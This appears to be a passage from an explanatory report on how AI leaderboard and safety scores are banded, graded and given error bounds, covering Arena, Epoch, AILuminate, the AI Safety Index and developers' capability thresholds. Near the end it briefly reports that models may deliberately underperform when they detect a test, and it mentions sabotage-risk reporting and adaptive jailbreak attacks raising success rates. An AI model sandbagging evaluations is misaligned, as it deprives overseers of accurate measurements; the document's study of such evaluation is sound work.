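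To calculate the probabilities, Kline and colleagues used an experiment that sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications to large US companies under randomly assigned names that suggested the applicant's race. They compared how often each company contacted Black and white applicants. Each company received at most 1,000 applications, which made its result noisy, so they used empirical Bayes methods. These methods estimate how much the companies truly differ and use that estimate to judge how far to trust each result.

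In practice this usually means shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the average. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) illustrates it with estimates of schools' effects on test scores in North Carolina. Among elementary schools, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. By the usual formula, about 82% of the variance reflects real differences between schools, so an estimate of 0.20 above average shrinks to about 0.16. The estimates for middle schools were more precise, and the same 0.20 shrinks only to 0.19.

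Shrinkage would suit AI leaderboards where some models have attempted fewer tasks than others. A high score on 50 tasks would move further towards the average than the same score on 500, which would also reduce the winner's curse. But shrinkage requires an estimate of how much the models truly differ, and seven models are too few to estimate this well.

### Making the grades consistent

Deciding each pair separately can produce contradictions. Kline and colleagues show this with three companies, and it can also happen with three AI models. Suppose the best estimates of their ability are 2.0 for K, 0.9 for L and 0 for M, each with an independent standard error of 1. With a threshold of 80%, K should have a higher grade than M, because it is 92% likely to be better. But K is only 78% likely to be better than L, and L is only 74% likely to be better than M, so K ties with L and L ties with M.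 As in Schmidt's chain, these ties would make K and M equal.

The solution is to consider only gradings without contradictions and choose the one with the highest expected score across all pairs. Each pair of models with different grades contributes λp − (1 − p), where p is the probability that their order is right. With λ at 0.25, grading K above M adds 0.15 points, K above L subtracts 0.02, and L above M subtracts 0.08.

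| Grading | Expected points |
|---|---|
| K, L and M together | 0 |
| K and L together, M below | 0.07 |
| K above, L and M together | 0.13 |
| All three separate | 0.05 |

The best grading puts K above the other two, which separates K from L even though that pair alone did not meet the 80% threshold. Joint optimisation makes the grades consistent and puts the boundary where it does the least harm, but it can still separate near-equals.

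Three models have few possible gradings, so one can check them by hand. For the 97 employers, which form 4,656 pairs, Kline and colleagues used integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions under fixed rules. A company that passes the 80% threshold against every other company is guaranteed a grade of its own at the end of the scale.

The result was four grades, which explained 70% of the variation in racial bias between the companies and put 5.6% of pairs in the wrong order. In a 2023 draft, these figures were 47% and 5.2%. Companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 23% more often than Black applicants. Nine companies got that grade, 11 got the best one, and the other 77 were in the two middle grades.

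The figure of 5.6% makes the grades look more dependable than they are, because it is a share of all pairs, including those with the same grade, which cannot be in the wrong order. Kline and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.46, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. This implies that 52% of pairs were in the right order and 43% were tied. When two companies had different grades, the order was wrong about 10% of the time.

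The four grades also depend on each company's industry, which the method took into account because companies in the same industry tended to behave alike. Using only each company's own results, the method produced three grades that explained 25% of the variation, with 3.9% of pairs in the wrong order. A leaderboard could similarly use results from a developer's other models when grading a model. The grades would be more accurate on average, but a new model could get a lower grade because its predecessors were weak, and its developer would have good reason to complain.

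### How Arena shows ties

Arena, the preference leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, used to show ties in the ranks themselves. Arena has since announced a new method. Every model now has a unique rank, based only on its score, and a separate "rank spread" with the best and worst ranks it could have. Arena derives the spread from the confidence intervals of all the models. The top of its text leaderboard later looked like this:

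| Rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,550 ± 13 | 3,309 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,547 ± 7 | 15,792 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,533 ± 8 | 9,426 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,526 ± 8 | 11,852 | 3 to 11 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1,523 ± 5 | 34,368 | 3 to 11 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1,522 ± 4 | 64,350 | 3 to 11 |
| 7 | Anthropic | 1,520 ± 7 | 15,331 | 3 to 14 |
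| 8 | Anthropic | 1,519 ± 5 | 49,021 | 4 to 13 |

The spreads in Arena's table fit a counting rule. The Meta model's interval runs from 1,525 to 1,541. No other model's interval is entirely above that, so Meta's model could be first. Six other models have intervals that reach above 1,525, and if all six were really better, Meta's model would be seventh. The eighth model's interval ends at 1,524, so that model counts as worse.

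The spread widens when there are fewer votes, as it should. The seventh-place model has fewer than a third as many votes as the eighth-place model, and its spread is wider. The unique ranks are a change for the worse, however, because someone who reads only the first column sees one winner, although the top two models are 3 points apart and have the same spread.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

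Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. If two scores have the same standard error, their intervals overlap until the gap between the scores exceeds 2 × 1.96, or 3.92, standard errors. But if the errors are independent, the difference is already significant at 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors. A reader who treats overlapping intervals as a tie will therefore miss significant differences between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors.

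In the Arena table, for example, the models in third and sixth place are 11 points apart, and their intervals overlap by one point. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error for the gap is √(8² + 4²), or about 9 points, so the difference is significant. Yet the sixth-place model's spread of possible ranks still includes third.

The problem is worse when models attempt the same tasks, as models A and B did. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 1.96 standard errors is significant, which is half the gap the overlap rule requires. Another common shortcut is to check whether one model's score lies inside the other's interval, but this is too lenient when scores are independent. It would indicate a difference between two equally good models 17% of the time.

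When errors are independent, the overlap rule wrongly separates two equally good models only about 0.6% of the time. That happens to be roughly the right strictness for someone making nine comparisons at once, but it is too strict for a buyer comparing two models and not strict enough for someone looking for differences anywhere on a list of 200.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes a 90% interval with almost every score. It calculates the uncertainty from 500 bootstrap samples of the underlying data, much like the resampled benchmarks described earlier. In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The intervals of ten other models overlapped with this one.

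One of the ten was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 156.5, but its interval was narrower and did not overlap the leader's. Treating every overlap as a tie would therefore put the lower-scoring model in the top group and leave the higher-scoring one out. The intervals should differ in width because the two scores are not equally precise, but using them to form groups would be a mistake.

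Some intervals are also lopsided. Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, with an interval that extends about 3 points below the score and 14 points above it. A band or a single margin of error would hide that the model could be much better than its score suggests but is unlikely to be much worse.

The scale also makes scores comparable over time. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no interval. Unlike a stanine, a score of 150 means the same thing after a new model takes the lead.

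### Eight models in each format

An invented example shows how the formats differ. Eight models attempt the same tasks. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is about what 400 tasks give. Any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, so the gap between them also has a standard error of 2 points. The hiring bands are fixed and 3.9 points wide. The grades use Kline and colleagues' rule with a λ of 0.25 and, for simplicity, no shrinkage. Band 1 and grade 1 are the best. The rank spreads follow Arena's counting rule.

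| Model | Score and 95% interval | Stanine | Hiring band | Grade | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84.0 (80.1 to 87.9) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Q | 83.0 (79.1 to 86.9) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| R | 81.5 (77.6 to 85.4) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| S | 79.5 (75.6 to 83.4) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| T | 78.5 (74.6 to 82.4) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 7 |
| U | 72.0 (68.1 to 75.9) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 to 7 |
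| V | 71.0 (67.1 to 74.9) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 7 |
| W | 60.0 (56.1 to 63.9) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The stanines, assigned by percentage, put P and Q one band apart, although their scores differ by only half a standard error. V and W are also one band apart, although V leads by 11 points. The hiring bands and the grades both keep P and Q together.

The next table shows how many groups each method would form if the models had got the same scores on a shorter or longer test.

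| Standard error | Different stanines | Hiring bands | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 points | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 points | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The stanines don't depend on the length of the test. The other two methods merge models when the data are poor and separate all eight when the data are good. Intervals likewise widen or narrow with the quality of the data. This adjustment is the main advantage of basing a format on measurement error, and it also means that a developer who pays for a longer test gets a more informative result.

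**Near-equals at a boundary.** The hiring bands separate R from S, 2 points apart, but keep P and R together, 2.5 points apart. The grades separate Q from R, 1.5 points apart, because R is 89% likely to be worse than P and cannot share a grade with Q without also sharing one with P. The tiers of Xu and colleagues have the same weakness. It is almost unavoidable on a crowded list such as the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the data cannot separate most neighbours.

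Exact scores with intervals have no such boundary unless readers create one by checking whether the intervals overlap. In the example, T's and U's intervals overlap, even though T leads by 6.5 points, more than three times the standard error of the gap.

**Comparisons over time.** Suppose a new model, X, scores 87.0. P, Q and T each drop a stanine. The hiring bands change even more, because they are measured down from the top score. X and P now form the first band, and Q, R and S form the second. Adding X has separated P from Q and put R and S together, although none of their scores has changed. The grades keep the same groups, but each existing group's number goes up by one.

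Error-based groups can also change when no new model arrives. As votes accumulate or a benchmark adds tasks, the errors shrink and a group may split, so a model can leave the top tier without getting worse. The move reflects better evidence, but readers could mistake it for a decline. The exact scores remain comparable as long as the tasks and the harness stay the same.

A good compromise for someone choosing a model is to print each exact score with an interval for its gap to one reference model. The eight models form 28 pairs, but a table with P as the reference needs only seven intervals. Q is 1.0 point behind P, give or take 3.9, and R is 2.5 behind, so neither is clearly worse than P. S is 4.5 behind and probably is worse. A website could let readers choose the reference. A company already using S could then see that P is a likely improvement and that R, only 2 points ahead of S, may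 not be.

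## Whether bands suit safety evaluations

People comparing capability scores usually want to know which model is better. With safety, they more often want to know whether a model is safe enough to use, and even the safest model on a list may not be. A stanine can't show this, because it only compares models with each other. Several organisations already publish coarse safety grades, and most try to apply a fixed standard instead.

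### The safest of an unsafe group

Suppose 25 models receive the same harmful requests, and the most cautious one complies with 20% of them. It has a percentile rank of 98 and a stanine of 9. If every developer then halved its model's compliance rate, all 25 would be much safer, but their stanines would stay the same. Scoring the models against a fixed norm group would show the improvement, though a 9 would still mean only that a model was safer than most of that group.

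Readers also need to know which end of the scale is good. A 9 could mean that a model is very safe if the test measures how well it refuses harmful requests, or very dangerous if the test measures how well it designs pathogens. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, prints "lower is better" next to its failure rates. Anyone averaging stanines from both kinds of test would have to reverse one set first, or a model's dangerous skills would raise its safety score.

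### Failures in fewer than 1% of trials

Suppose model C gives a harmful answer to one of 1,000 test prompts and model D to ten. D fails ten times as often, although their safe-answer rates, 99.9% and 99.0%, look almost the same. At these rates, a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers from C and 10,000 from D. If the models were equally likely to fail, 11 failures would split at least this unevenly about 1.2% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant.

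Stanines can hide the difference between C and D. If bands are set by distance from the mean, and the norm group averages 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points, each inner band is 2.5 points wide. Band 7 starts at 98.75%, so C and D both get a 7, as would any model with up to 12 failures. Bands set by the percentage of models in each could separate C from D if enough models scored between them. But they could also separate a model with one failure from a model with two, and a gap of one failure is no evidence of a real difference.

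The usual error bars don't work when a model has no failures. The formula used earlier gives such a model a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail.

A better method is to work out which failure rates could plausibly produce no failures. A model that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, which is 4.9% when p is 1%. Completing 300 trials without a failure therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%, and doesn't rule out any lower rate. D would pass such a test 5% of the time and C 74% of the time. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

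People who want a harmful answer can also keep trying. In reports from November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but a gap of about 4 points can still matter a lot when both scores are close to 100%.

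### AILuminate's five grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbots on the ratio between failure rates, which suits rare failures better than a difference in points. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate Safety benchmark has 12,000 private prompts per language, covering 12 hazards such as weapons, self-harm and privacy. Specially trained language models classify each response by whether it violates the benchmark's rules.

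*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains how the percentage of violating responses becomes a grade. The last column below applies its rules to 12,000 responses, assuming that the reference system has 240 violations, or 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
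| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

MLCommons builds the reference from the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. At least two such systems therefore always get a Good or better. Four of the grades depend on this reference, and only Excellent has a fixed threshold.

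On this scale C would get an Excellent and D a Very Good. But if small open models improved until the reference rate was 1%, D would drop to Good with the same answers, and at 0.6% it would drop to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard. If it keeps improving, the scheme will need new cuts, because at a reference rate of 0.2% the cut for Very Good would be the same as the cut for Excellent.

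A buyer could easily misread "Good" as "safe enough." MLCommons explains on its results page that the grade means a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art, so it is a relative grade rather than an absolute one.

An open working group made the benchmark's design decisions by consensus. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which develop models themselves, co-wrote the paper.

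The grading rules leave no margin for error when a system scores near a cut. With 12,000 responses, chance in the choice of prompts matters little, because a violation rate of 1% has a standard error of only 0.09 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the labelling models the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the labelling to miss as few violations as possible, which produces many false alarms, and they acknowledge that a system's error band can span several grades. They argue that the effect on grades is much smaller because the reference is subject to the same false alarms.

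That argument is only partly right, because adding the same false alarms to two failure rates brings their ratio closer to 1. Suppose the labelling models wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses. A reference that truly fails 1% of the time would score about 2%, and a system that truly fails 0.1% of the time would score about 1.1%. The system's true ratio of 0.1 would be rated Excellent, but its measured ratio of 0.55 would be rated only Good.

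With that many false alarms, hardly any system could get an Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system has received one on either the main benchmark or this draft companion, which tests prompts designed to get around safeguards. This could be because the systems are unsafe or because of false alarms. In its FAQ on the draft, MLCommons describes the evaluator's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

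### Letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute says the experts graded on "absolute performance standards". It averaged their grades into a score on the US college scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a D 1.0.

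The first three columns below come from the index. The fourth shows the letter whose value is nearest to the score, and the fifth shows the stanine each company would get by percentage among the nine companies.

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter | Stanine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 6 |
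| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 6 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | 3 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 2 |

An absolute scale can give every company a poor grade. Anthropic's stanine of 8 sounds far better than its C+. The contrast is starker in existential safety, which concerns the risk of losing control of very advanced AI. The best grade there was a D+, and six companies got an F. If stanines were assigned by percentage, those six would share a 4, only one band below the middle.

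Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also get the same letter, while stanines would separate them over a gap of 0.01. But letters have boundaries too. The published grades fit a rule that rounds down, so OpenAI's 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and readers can't tell from the letters alone whether its score fell by only 0.02 or by much more. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades and reduce the number of failing companies from three to one.

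The institute prints the scores, so readers can see how close each company was to a cut. The individual grades are confidential, which hides how far the experts disagreed. If the final score is a simple average of the seven experts' scores, a single expert could have lifted OpenAI to a C+ by scoring it 0.14 higher, which is less than half the step between a C and a C+. Each expert also decided how to weigh the indicators, so another panel might grade the same evidence differently.

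### Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability thresholds

AI developers also sort their models into a few broad levels of danger, which determine the safeguards each model needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) has four main thresholds. One covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers systems that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic suggests judging this second threshold against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That standard is absolute, because it doesn't move when other models improve.

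Anthropic sets these thresholds itself and can change them, as it did in May 2026 with the one for new weapons. Its own experts assess the risks, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute recommends replacing these verbal thresholds with quantitative ones.

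The thresholds are absolute, but Anthropic's response to them is partly relative. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to it. Its board and a separate trust must then approve the decision.

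Three statements from November 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed such a line. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, or for the company to expect that it will. METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

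The other two statements came from Anthropic. In its 9 November report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Reporting only "met" or "not met" would hide that distinction.

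Anthropic had already treated doubt as a reason for caution. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels by their potential for severe harm. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to such harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. These levels are also absolute, and OpenAI sets them. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, but the Future of Life Institute objects that top management can overrule that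 group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests and does not yet specify the response to a Critical result.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker than finding one, but acting on it makes sense if a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm. If a missed danger is 39 times as bad, a company should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Kline and colleagues weighed mistakes the same way but required 80% certainty before ranking one employer above another, whereas a developer may need to act on a danger that probably isn't there.

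### Arguments for and against coarse safety grades

Coarse grades make it harder to sell a model on a trivial advantage. MLCommons allows companies to publicise an official result by linking to it or by stating the overall grade, along with details such as the version and date. If the cut for Very Good is 1%, companies whose systems have violation rates of 0.9% and 1.0% can both advertise a Very Good. But a company whose system is at 1.1% can only advertise a Good, so a company just inside the cut can still exaggerate a small lead.

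Grades can also make decisions clearer. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help people without technical training answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system. Such questions need a cutoff. If the cutoff has an agreed consequence, as in OpenAI's rule for High models, an awkward result is also harder to explain away. Nine bands would not have this advantage unless they had consequences attached.

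However, coarse grades can hide a decline in safety. With the reference rate at 2%, a system's violations could rise fivefold, from 24 to 120, without changing its grade of Very Good. Reporting the exact rates would show the increase.

The cuts between bands are also somewhat arbitrary, because harm is unlikely to change abruptly at 1.5 times the reference rate or at 2.3 grade points. This objection also partly applies to exact scores, since anyone who uses them to approve or reject a model must choose a limit. But with exact scores, a hospital can set a stricter limit than a games company.

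Combining unlike harms is as much of a problem for exact scores as for bands. Suppose AILuminate's prompts were divided equally among the 12 hazards, and the reference had 20 violations in each. One system has 10 violations in each hazard, while another has 109 in weapons and one in each of the other 11. Both have 120 violations, an exact rate of 1.0% and an overall grade of Very Good. Only separate results would show the second system's Poor grade on weapons, so it helps that MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard.

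Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five evaluations to measure how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. If an index averaged the two rates, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 81% of harmless ones would get the same score as one that refused 81% and answered 99%, though most organisations buying a model would want to know which kind it was.

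Evidence also suggests that safety consists of several qualities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. A single safety score mixes these together, whether it is banded or exact. The researchers also warn that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which would distort both kinds of score.

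Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions can be enough to estimate a model's score on several of these benchmarks. Such a short test would be much cheaper, but passing it wouldn't show that failures are rare. If a model fails none of the ten questions, the upper bound on its failure rate, based only on the number of failures, is still 26%.

Another weakness of fixed prompts is that real attackers adapt. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. A test with fixed prompts could miss this vulnerability to improved attacks, however its organisers reported the results. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, similarly objects that OpenAI's thresholds apply only to specific dangers that the company has identified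 and can measure.

### A pass mark that allows for error

Organisations that need a yes-or-no answer could apply their limit to the upper bound on the failure rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose a model passes only if the 95% upper bound is below 1%. C passes because one failure in 1,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.47%. D fails because its upper bound is 1.7%. A model with no failures in 200 trials also fails, with an upper bound of 1.5%. Its developer could then run more trials.

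This rule sets an absolute limit and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The rule is harsh when tests are short. A model whose true failure rate is 0.5% would pass a test of 1,000 prompts only 44% of the time, but it would almost always pass one with 5,000. Developers of safe models would have a reason to run longer tests. Someone would still have to justify the 1% limit, which should probably be much lower for help with weapons than for bad financial advice.
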